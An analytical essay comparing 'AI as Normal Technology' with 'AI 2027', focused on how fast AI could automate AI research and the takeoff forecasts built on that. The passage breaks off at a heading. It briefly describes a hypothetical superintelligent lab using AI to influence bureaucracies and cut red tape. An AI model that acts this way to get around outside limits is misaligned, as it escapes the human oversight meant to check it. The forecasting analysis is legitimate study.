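# Does "AI as Normal Technology" underrate AI that automates AI research?

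## The two forecasts and the question that divides them

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy as electricity and the internet did, with large effects that take decades to arrive. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay on 15 April 2025. On 3 April, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, had published *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues. In that scenario, AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and by the end of 2027 they are far better than the best people at every cognitive task.

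Readers soon took the two works as opposite poles of the debate, and their authors have more or less accepted this. They disagree most about AI systems becoming able to do the research that makes AI systems better. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think nearly everything important follows from this event, while Narayanan and Kapoor gave it a few sentences.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor predict

The word "normal" has caused Narayanan and Kapoor a good deal of trouble. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean that AI is dull or minor. Their companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), summarizes the thesis as a long causal chain in which many things have to happen after a company improves a model before anyone outside the company feels the effect. Benefits and harms therefore come when people deploy AI, not when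 a laboratory develops it. When the forecasters ask what the world will look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will look pretty much like 2025.

Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately say less about later dates, because they think writing detailed scenarios only makes sense to people who already share the other side's assumptions. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander guessed at a timeline of 50 to 100 years, based on Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with the gap between industrialisation and electrification, and said the figure was his and not theirs. The two sides later published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which gives a firmer forecast. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI systems.

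The forecast that AI's effects will take decades rests on four stages between a discovery and its effects: methods, applications, adoption and diffusion. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate all four with one example. The method is the large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which can write computer code. The application is a code editor that a company builds around the model. Adoption begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps for themselves, such as one that splits the bills in a shared flat. The example of diffusion, which the slides call "adaptation", is "extreme personalization". Presumably that means people expect software to fit them individually, and firms that sold one budgeting program to everybody have had to find another business.

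Something different slows each stage. Researchers crowd around fashionable ideas and neglect others. According to an O'Reilly interview about Narayanan and Kapoor's framework, a model that usually writes good code is still some way from being a product, because people expect software to behave consistently and language models don't. Users have to learn the tool, and they hold back where mistakes are dangerous. Organisations, laws and norms change more slowly still. Use can trail far behind access. According to the guide, almost a year after OpenAI put its "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

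None of this requires AI to stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough tomorrow should make anyone more or less sympathetic to their view. This position is coherent, but it makes the thesis hard to test, because news from AI labs mostly concerns methods, while the thesis is mostly about applications, adoption and diffusion. An AI system that automates AI research would also act on methods, at least at first. Much of the disagreement is over whether the other three stages would then speed up too or continue at their own pace.

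### What the forecasters predict

Kokotajlo directs the AI Futures Project and used to work on governance and scenario planning at OpenAI. In 2021 he published a forecast of the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call it eerily accurate about the technology but not about its social effects, and Kokotajlo has conceded the latter point. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, he wrote the scenario's content with Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialises in forecasting chip production. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote it to be readable.

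AI 2027 follows an invented company, OpenBrain, which builds AI agents mainly to speed up its own research. In early 2026 those agents let it improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without them. By January 2027 they let it do so three times as fast, and within that year the agents go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming every human at every task. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down. AI 2027 acknowledges that its forecast becomes less certain as the story proceeds. Through the end of 2026 it largely extends existing trends. After that, AI's own contribution to research starts to change those trends, and AI 2027 says the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold about five times slower or faster than it describes.

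The title of *AI 2027* has misled people about its dates. A later note in the scenario explains that 2027 was its authors' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, with medians somewhat later. The joint statement gives their medians for what both sides agreed to call strong AGI, meaning AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as top humans at virtually everything. When the scenario came out, the medians were 2028 for Kokotajlo, 2031 for Lifland and 2031 for Larsen. By the time of the statement, they were 2030, 2035 and 2033.

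That is a slip of two to four years in about seven months. The following month, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had implied, in significant part because the forecasters had become less optimistic about how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. A later date does not refute their forecast, and 2033 is still very soon. But the whole argument depends on that speedup, and lowering their estimate of it moved the forecasters closer to their critics.

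### AI that works on AI

Compute is computing power, which AI companies use to train models, run them, and do research experiments. Training compute is usually measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. The scenario puts GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ FLOPs and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as many. Software progress means getting a better model from the same compute, through better algorithms, data, or training methods. The forecasters credit improved algorithms with about half of current AI progress. They also think feedback is faster for software, since a company can use a better algorithm in its next training run almost at once, while a better chip design has to wait for a factory.

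AI R&D automation means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. It could lead to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Writers differ on how little human involvement a process must have to count as RSI, and some disputes about whether RSI has begun are really about this definition.

An intelligence explosion, in which progress gets faster and faster over a short period, is one possible outcome of recursive self-improvement (RSI). Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) focuses mainly on a software-driven version, in which AI improves vastly within months or years, mostly through more efficient use of compute rather than more compute. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* separates the initial speed-up, when AI takes over from people, from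 any later acceleration. AI could double the pace of research and leave it there, or the pace could keep doubling at shorter and shorter intervals until it hit physical limits.

The forecasters measure how much AI speeds up research with what they call the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including time spent waiting for experiments to finish, so it will usually be much smaller than the speed-up on any one task.

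The multiplier is also a relative speed, so even a very large one can produce a modest total gain if little is left to discover. In the scenario's example, the cost of training a model of some fixed quality has been halving once a year, and AI then speeds research up a hundredfold. The cost would now halve every 3.65 days. But if only five to ten halvings were left, these gains would stop after roughly 18 to 37 days.

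### What an AI researcher does all day

Whether AI can do AI research depends on what that research involves. People outside the field tend to picture it as either pure programming or pure inspiration.

In a typical project, a researcher might suspect that a model would learn more from the same text if training began with the easier passages. She first has to decide whether this is worth a few weeks of work when she has a dozen other ideas. She then designs a fair test, with two training runs that are identical except for the order of the text, writes the code and debugs it on a tiny model. Next she needs a run large enough to give a meaningful result, so she waits for chips that other people in the company also want. If the new ordering turns out slightly better, she has to judge whether the difference is real or noise, whether it would hold in a model a thousand times larger, and whether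 to ask for more compute or drop the idea.

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide this work into experiment selection, which covers having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results, and experiment implementation, which covers coding, running and monitoring experiments. The scenario uses the similar terms "research taste" and "research engineering". They think implementation is easier to automate. There is a lot of existing code to learn from, and a computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but there is no quick way to check whether a piece of research was worth doing.

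In their picture of a typical month in a lab, most of the compute is tied up in one big training run. Teams divide the rest, and each manages perhaps one small-scale run a week, with miniature runs in between to catch bugs. The ideas that survive go on to larger tests, and a few end up in the big run. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiment, so little compute sits idle. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves say that programmers who worked a hundred times faster would therefore not make the lab a hundred times faster, because waiting for results, discussing them and choosing the next experiment would become the bottlenecks. Much of the disagreement is about how much faster the lab would get.

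### How the exchange has gone

- 3 April 2025: the AI Futures Project publishes *AI 2027*.
- 15 April 2025: Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appears. It was not a reply. They had timed it for a Knight Institute symposium, and they describe the closeness of the dates as pure coincidence.
- April to summer 2025: the two sides record debates with each other, Kokotajlo against Kapoor, Kokotajlo against Narayanan, and Lifland against Kapoor. Narayanan also argues the matter out with Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and had read drafts of the scenario, in Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*
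- July 2025: Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attend a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. The participants look for strong disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, fail to find any.
- Summer 2025: Alexander replies to the essay at length in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He and his colleagues began it in July, two days after Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had called itself "MechaHitler".
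- September 2025: Narayanan and Kapoor publish their guide. It answers Alexander on a few points but declines to go through his reply line by line, on the grounds that the two sides were talking past each other.
- November 2025: Asterisk publishes the joint statement, which Carlini had drafted and the others reworked until they could all put their names to it.
- 2026: the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, still has the essay's question down as the fundamental one in May, and the argument starts up again in September.

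### Two charges against the essay

Alexander's reply covers six of the essay's theses, but he calls the speed of AI self-improvement "our key point of disagreement" and says the essay makes it "something of a sideshow". He and his colleagues expect AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, and the loop to produce systems so capable that the essay's estimates of what AI cannot do become irrelevant.

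One criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor is that they say too little about recursive self-improvement (RSI). They partly accept this, and wrote in the guide that they "could have been much more explicit". Another is that what they do say is wrong, and on this they concede very little. They reply that RSI is not a crux for them because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the AI system, where a better design cannot remove them.

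The criticism that "AI as Normal Technology" says too little about recursive self-improvement is hard to separate from the criticism that it is wrong about it. If the outside obstacles hold, a few sentences were about what the subject deserved. If AI systems can get around those obstacles, or if most of them do not exist inside an AI company, then Narayanan and Kapoor passed quickly over the main way their forecast could fail.

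## What the essay says about AI improving itself

Narayanan and Kapoor open Part I of the essay, "The Speed of Progress", by asking whether AI will advance gradually or in jumps, perhaps even into a technological singularity. They discuss adoption and diffusion before applications and methods, so they reach AI systems that do AI research only late in Part I, after making most of their case for slow change.

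The essay discusses AI improving itself only briefly. Alexander's reply for the AI Futures Project quotes about 330 words, nearly all of the passage on the speed of methods. Narayanan and Kapoor say the essay is more than 15,000 words long. It has four sentences on recursive self-improvement, 67 words in all, and more than ninety words on the example of self-driving cars, also in Part I.

In a note to readers, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they are brief because they are stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition, and because answering every counterargument would make the paper several times longer. They say they will elaborate in follow-ups. That seems fair, but their introduction already relies on an answer to this counterargument. They write that they don't try to picture the world any further ahead because they reject "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI goes from roughly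 human ability to far beyond it within months or a few years. The introduction gives no reason for rejecting them, so a reader has to look for one in Part I.

### Why faster methods are supposed not to matter

Narayanan and Kapoor begin the passage on methods by saying that very little of their argument depends on progress in methods. Their argument that AI's impact will be slow rests on a feedback loop between innovation and diffusion, and they think the argument would hold even if progress in methods could be "arbitrarily sped up". They use "invention" for developing new methods and "innovation" for building products, so the loop runs between products and the people who use them. A company releases a product, learns how it fails in ordinary use, and builds a better version.

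"AI as Normal Technology" illustrates the loop with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, and with self-driving cars. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which improved the software. But each round had to take place on real roads, where mistakes are dangerous, and safety limited how much bigger each round could be than the one before. The process took more than two decades. On this view, a car company with a brilliant new learning algorithm would still need years of cautious testing.

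From this, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that benefits and risks arise "primarily" from deployment, and that how fast methods improve is "not directly relevant" to impact. The words "primarily" and "directly" leave room for methods to have some effect, since better methods make better products possible.

This is the best-supported claim in the passage, because much of Part I is evidence for it. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on statistical techniques several decades old. But this evidence is about organisations that use AI in risky settings, and an AI company improving its own models is a different kind of user. When the company gives its newest model to its own researchers, it is both developer and user, so the line between development and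 deployment, on which the claim depends, becomes hard to draw.

In a reply to Thompson in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that slow diffusion supports their argument about jobs, while their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. They pointed out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Someone who misuses a model is still deploying it, so Narayanan and Kapoor's general statement about deployment holds. But attackers don't face the delays that slow deployment elsewhere, and the speed at which new capabilities arrive determines how long defenders have to prepare. The speed of progress in methods therefore matters much more for misuse than "not directly relevant" suggests.

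A stronger version of the feedback argument would bear much more directly on RSI. Steve Newman's summary of the essay, in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, has each step of AI progress waiting until people have widely deployed the previous one. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan takes a similar view, that learning from the internet is over and AI now has to learn by doing. If this applied to methods as well as products, an AI company could not get far ahead of the world by having its models improve one another, because the models would lack the experience they needed. That would be a real argument against an intelligence explosion, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't make it in the passage on methods. They grant for the sake of argument that methods could speed up without limit and say that impact would be slow anyway. Newman's summary also omits the essay's paragraph on RSI, which Narayanan and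 Kapoor, who read the post in draft, apparently didn't mind.

### What counts as progress in methods

Narayanan and Kapoor say that how fast methods improve hardly matters, but they also discuss what limits that speed. The number of papers on AI and machine learning has been doubling in under two years, and they doubt that progress has kept pace. They suggest that one measure of progress is how often new central ideas replace old ones. By that measure the field may be doing badly, because researchers herd around popular ideas. As evidence, they cite the decades in which the field sidelined neural networks, and a large citation study which found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in crowded fields.

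Narayanan and Kapoor support this step with a historical case and a study, although they say only that "perhaps" the study's description fits AI research today. This step also accounts for most of what they say about limits on methods. Herding is the only limit that Narayanan's slides list for that stage.

A shortage of new central ideas does not by itself show that software progress, as the forecasters measure it, is slow. They measure it by the fall in compute needed to train a model of a given quality, and a field can do very well on that measure while its central ideas stay the same. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had been dominant for most of a decade when the essay appeared, and language models built on it improved enormously over that time. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that such gains eventually run out without new ideas, which may be true.

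People also herd, for reasons that include careers and fashion. AI systems that do AI research might herd less, because trying an unfashionable idea wouldn't hurt their reputations. They might also herd more, because they learned from the same papers as everybody else. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this question in their paragraph on RSI.

### The four sentences on RSI

Narayanan and Kapoor write that it "remains to be seen" whether AI-conducted AI research can help with this problem. They allow that recursive self-improvement in methods may be possible and may bring unbounded speed-ups in methods. This concession does little to weaken their argument, given what they have just said about arbitrarily fast methods. They give two reasons for not expecting self-improvement to look the way people imagine. AI development "already relies heavily on AI", and they think a gradual increase in automation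 is more likely than "a singular, discontinuous moment when recursive self-improvement is achieved".

Neither of these two sentences includes an example or a figure. By 2025 few people disputed that AI development relies on AI, but people drew opposite conclusions from it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) hosted in July 2025, describes both. Some observers take AI's growing part in research at the leading companies as evidence that full automation is on the way, while others see a mundane extension of the software tools researchers have always used. Narayanan and Kapoor evidently hold something like the second view, but their opponents could cite the same fact.

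The prediction of a gradual increase has a different problem, because a gradual increase can still be fast. In the forecasters' own scenario, the research speed-up grows step by step, with no single moment at which RSI begins. Alexander agrees in his reply that there is no discontinuity.

Even if automation rises steadily, research can speed up at an increasing rate. Suppose AI takes over one more percentage point of research work every month, does its share instantly, and leaves people to do the rest at their old pace. If AI does a share *a* of the work, research runs 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast as it did without AI. Going from 50% to 90% of the work takes 40 months and raises the speed-up from 2 to 10. Going from 90% to 98% takes only eight months and raises it from 10 to 50. No real laboratory works like this, since even an AI researcher has to wait for chips, and the last few points of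 automation may be far harder than the earlier ones. The assumption of a steady monthly rise therefore favors the forecasters. Still, the claim that automation will be gradual, on its own, conflicts with very little of what they believe.

The sentence makes the useful point that nobody should wait for an unmistakable event before deciding that recursive self-improvement (RSI) has begun. But it gives no reason to think RSI will be slow or weak.

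### What Narayanan and Kapoor added in September 2025

Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explained the view behind the four sentences. They argued that obstacles outside the AI system would keep RSI from leading to superintelligence. They also restated their thesis, saying explicitly that it holds even if AI improves itself.

The guide's position is clearer than the essay's, and stronger in one respect. The essay holds that outside limits slow AI's effects on the world, and the guide adds that they also limit the building of powerful AI. The guide doesn't explain how they do this inside an AI company, where building the next model depends mostly on chips, data and ideas.

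In a footnote to the same paragraph, Narayanan and Kapoor partly retract this, acknowledging that their whole thesis might be wrong and that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved".

The footnote is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that RSI is not a crux for them. A crux is a belief that would change your overall view if you changed your mind about it, and RSI could weaken their view without overturning it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they are 90% sure of their thesis in a world without RSI and 70% sure in a world with it. Learning that RSI had arrived would make them less confident, but they would still believe the thesis. If the second figure were 30%, the same news would reverse their view, and RSI would be a crux.

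They give no figures, and said in the essay that they had not tried to quantify probabilities, so it is hard to know which case is closer to their view. But they write elsewhere in the guide that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong.

How far off RSI is matters more because of the footnote, though the essay treats the question as secondary. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer the forecasters by showing that outside limits would hold even with RSI, or that RSI is a long way off. If they were certain of the outside limits, the timing of RSI would matter little to their argument. Once they admit some doubt about those limits, part of their confidence has to come from the belief that RSI is far away.

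### Does the essay explain why RSI is far off?

Narayanan and Kapoor write in the guide that recursive self-improvement may not be a crux, but that the essay does explain why the AI community is "nowhere close" to it.

The paragraph that names RSI contains no such explanation and no estimate of how far away RSI is. The remark that AI development already relies heavily on AI suggests, if anything, that the process has started. If automation rises by degrees and there is probably no moment when anyone achieves RSI, it is also unclear what the field is "nowhere close" to, or what the footnote means by RSI being "achieved". Narayanan and Kapoor later use the term more firmly. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), they and their colleagues define RSI as the automation of AI research using AI agents and call it a milestone.

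The discussion of herding comes closer to an explanation. If RSI requires a new paradigm, and AI researchers are bad at finding new paradigms, then RSI is probably distant. Narayanan and Kapoor more or less say this in the guide, where they suggest that the AI community may be worse at finding new paradigms than other scientific communities. They add that they now see many more unsolved research problems than they had realised, though they don't list them. The essay's passage lacks the premise that today's methods cannot achieve RSI on their own. Without that premise, herding shows only that the field may be slow to replace the transformer, not that anyone needs to replace it before AI can do AI research.

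The passage most likely to bear on AI improving itself is the end of Part I of "AI as Normal Technology". There Narayanan and Kapoor recall what the pioneers of AI took to be the field's two big challenges, and they warn about overoptimism. They also point out that in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, is already "sample efficient" but works only for a limited set of tasks. The lesson seems to be that people have underestimated how far AI still had to go, and that a breakthrough that looks general can turn out to be narrow.

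That argument is a decent reason to expect that AI that can do everything is a long way off, but AI that automates AI research is a narrower target. A system might be extremely good at writing code, running experiments and reading results while remaining useless at many other things, and in the forecasters' scenario software engineering comes first. The essay's four sentences on RSI don't refer to the argument, so a reader who wanted to know why RSI is far off would have to piece the case together from elsewhere in Part I. The guide gives the essay too much credit on this point.

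Narayanan and Kapoor have since put some of this argument together themselves. In the 2026 post, they say agents will speed up progress on narrow tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making AI systems more efficient, but they don't expect this to lead to "broad RSI or explosive progress". They add that they would be wrong about the pace if the bottlenecks to fully automated research turn out to be easy to resolve, in which case "we should expect dramatic returns to AI progress".

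The forecasters are right that the essay says too little about AI improving itself, and Narayanan and Kapoor have largely conceded this. Their brevity is understandable given what they believe about limits outside the AI system. But the essay rejects fast takeoff in its introduction, and its only paragraph on the process that would cause one states its main conclusion without arguing for it.

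## Why the forecasters treat automated research as the crux

Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, calls the disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". He seems to mean that the two sides start from different pictures of the future, so arguing over particular claims won't settle much. He expects a self-improvement loop within ten years, and if it arrives, the essay's judgements about what AI can't do will no longer hold. For example, "AI as Normal Technology" claims that AI can far outperform people only in fairly simple games like chess, which have few sources of error. Alexander thinks this describes weak early systems.

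Much of the rest of his reply also depends on the loop. He thinks AI labs, the government and the military are the adopters who matter most, and he expects a lab with superintelligence to use it to overcome outside obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Without the loop, his case against slow diffusion rests on evidence such as a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept figures like that and still expect the transformation to take decades.

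This is why he objects that RSI is "something of a sideshow" in the essay. But he answers the essay's passage on the speed of research in only two short paragraphs. In one, he says, not quite fairly, that Narayanan and Kapoor admit AI research is going very fast by all metrics, but they said that only about the number of papers. For the positive case, he refers readers to the AI Futures Project's forecasts of when the loop will start and how fast it will run, and he calls the project's work as a whole his strongest response. His objection is therefore only about as strong as those forecasts.

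### Gradual and fast

Alexander agrees that automation will increase gradually, but compares the increase to Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, yet "you still wouldn't want to ski down it".

In the takeoff forecast, the research speed-up rises from 5 times to 25 times in about four months, or about 10% a week if the growth rate is constant. Narayanan and Kapoor don't give a rate of their own.

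Gradualness does help them, though. If the pace climbs smoothly, outsiders can measure moderate speed-ups before the steep part. Most of the forecasters' own recent revisions come from measurements of that early period.

### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland start their takeoff forecast from a superhuman coder. To meet their definition, a company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best programmer. At that stage, people still decide which experiments are worth running.

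A superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job as well as the best human researcher, with the same thirtyfold advantages in speed and numbers. A superintelligent AI researcher is better than the best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the company's median researcher. Superintelligence is much better than the best human at every cognitive task, including those unrelated to AI.

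For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would need to complete it without AI's help or more training compute. They also estimate how many times faster AI makes research at each milestone. A simulation then raises the speed-up smoothly from one milestone to the next and calculates the calendar time.

| Milestone | Research speed-up | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone (median) | Simulated time to the next milestone (median) |
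|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5× | 4 years (plus a 15% chance of no time at all) | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25× | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250× | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Superintelligence | 2,000× | | |

Dividing the human time by the simulated time gives a rough average speed-up for each step. Four years of human work in 0.3 years is about 13 times normal speed, which lies between 5 and 25, as it should. The later steps average about 63 and 600 times normal speed.

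Without AI, each step would take people nearly five times as long as the one before. The simulated steps don't get longer, because the speed-up from AI grows at least as fast as the difficulty. If the speed-up had stayed at 5x, the three steps would take roughly 0.8, 4 and 19 years, and superintelligence would arrive about 24 years after the superhuman coder. That timeline would be compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The forecasters' conclusion therefore needs AI that codes brilliantly and also keeps getting better at deciding what to try.

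If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast for superintelligence is April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100. So they give some probability to a very long wait between automated coding and superintelligence.

### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland get the figure of 5 for the superhuman coder by multiplying guesses. They suppose that coding gets about a hundred times faster and estimate how much this would speed up a lab that still has to wait for its experiments. They think the lab could give its best project all the chips for a while (1.5 to 3 times faster), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste fewer runs (1.2 to 2) and design more elaborate tests (1.1 to 1.5). They take a little off because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. The product is 5.8, which they round down to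 5.

When Kokotajlo and Lifland extended this method to the superhuman AI researcher, it gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high, so they turned to surveys. One calculation starts with researchers who work thirty times as fast on the same chips and gives 26. Another starts with guesses by five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a similar situation and gives 24. They were surprised that the results agreed so well, but both calculations include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best one, so the results are less independent than they look.

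To estimate the speedup from a superintelligent AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster their company would go if everyone were as good as the best person there rather than the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, or 3.25 times counting only skill at choosing experiments. Since the superintelligent researcher is two such steps beyond the best human, they squared 3.25 and multiplied 25 by the result, roughly 10. The 2,000 for superintelligence extends the same reasoning. The pace of the steepest part of the curve, where there are no humans to compare with, is therefore based on eight people's impressions of their colleagues.

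The human-only times are similar. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that an automated researcher of median skill would represent about ten years of research, and that reaching the level of the best would take five more, which raises total effort by half, from 10 years to 15. For a jump twice as large, total effort would have to grow by half two more times, to about 34 years, so the jump would take 19 years. If reaching the best took ten years rather than five, the larger jump would take 60 years instead of 19.

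Kokotajlo and Lifland call the 5 "just a guess", and in December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from. They also asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch, whose median estimates were 0.55 years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher and another year to get to a superintelligent one. That is two to three times slower than Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates, though still very fast.

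In Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, an outside reader put the speed-up at the end of the AI 2027 scenario at 2,500 times, or a decade of progress every day or so, and wished that AI 2027 had included more detail about which activities make up AI research. The takeoff forecast provides some of that detail by describing what a lab would do with a superhuman coder, but for the later milestones it mostly infers the speed-up from how much the best people outperform the median. I think the forecast is more useful as a statement of what would have to be true for an intelligence explosion than as evidence that one is coming.

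### How the dates have moved

The forecasters have kept the overall shape of this forecast but changed most of the numbers. Lifland moved his dates moderately later in May 2025 after feedback, according to a note in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, he credits Peter Johnson and a writer called titotal with finding real faults in the timelines model.

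The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, which pushed the forecast for full coding automation back by several years, uses a lower bar than the superhuman coder, called the automated coder. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland told AXRP that his median time from automated coder to superintelligence was two years, with roughly a one-in-five chance of ten years or more. The earlier 2025 forecast had about one year, but started from the more capable superhuman coder.

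In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the things they could measure was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to 75%. A critic at Second Thoughts replied that the average obscured the most important measure, the speed-up of AI research. By the forecasters' own grading, that speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted, while benchmark scores and data centre construction held the average up. Someone on the forecasters' side answered that the revenue of leading AI companies had since overtaken the scenario. Revenue is evidence of demand for AI but little evidence of whether AI speeds up research, so the critic had the stronger argument at the time.

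The forecasts moved earlier again in April. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the AI Futures Project (2026) brought Lifland's forward from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had been relying on time horizons, a measure from the nonprofit evaluator METR of how long a task, in human working time, AI can complete at a given success rate. New models had kept up the fast trend. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

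*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a method that sets its threshold in coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies, rather than in hours or years. Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, ending in spring 2028. Extrapolating revenue and extrapolating time horizons each gave nearly the same date. Kokotajlo took some comfort from the agreement, though he had guessed the inputs to all three methods, and the AI Futures Project says subconscious bias may have affected the choices.

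The August update also lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs. The earlier forecast assumed that companies could use better algorithms almost immediately, but the AI Futures Project now accounts for the need to train a new model first. The forecasters also said their dates assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

In November the forecast changed much more sharply. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster, had given only even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect one in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The main cause was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic is making AI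 progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters used this to estimate an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, which puts reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They extrapolated from there in several ways. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their model that match the 1.7 gives February 2027. The date is later if the runs must also match an estimate of 1.2 for May.

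Lifland and colleagues wrote the post in a hurry and say it may contain modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions. I think the uncertainty in the input matters more. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and a figure near the bottom of that range would remove most of the reason for the November revision. The forecasters moved their dates later in December 2025 and earlier in November 2026, both times largely because of new estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of it. Their dates are very sensitive to this number, which nobody has measured well.

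### Five links

Alexander doesn't set out his argument as a chain, but it has roughly these links:

1. AI labs put each new model to work on their own research almost at once.
2. The models come to do the whole of that research, including the choice of experiments.
3. Doing the tasks faster makes AI progress faster, even though experiments still take time and chips.
4. Each improvement makes AI better at finding the next one, by enough to outrun the growing difficulty of research.
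5. The resulting systems can overcome the limits outside the lab.

The takeoff forecast covers the middle of this chain. It assumes that the lab uses its own AI, and it ends at superintelligence without describing the effects on hospitals or courts. Alexander addresses both ends with short arguments that labs face little regulation and that future AI may need much less data than today's systems to learn from the world.

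If each of the five links had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold about a third of the time. But the links aren't independent. An AI that chooses experiments better than any person makes an accelerating loop much more likely, and a loop that runs for a while makes it more likely that AI can get around outside limits. So multiplying the five chances gives too low a probability for the forecasters' case, although it does show how much they are asking readers to accept.

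Narayanan and Kapoor mostly doubt the last link, from AI progress in the lab to effects outside it, so recursive self-improvement isn't a crux for them. The forecasters think that if the automated research loop runs, AI will very probably overcome the limits outside the lab, so nearly all of their uncertainty is about the loop. The two sides could agree on the odds of an intelligence explosion inside a lab and still disagree about whether it matters most.

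### Narayanan's list

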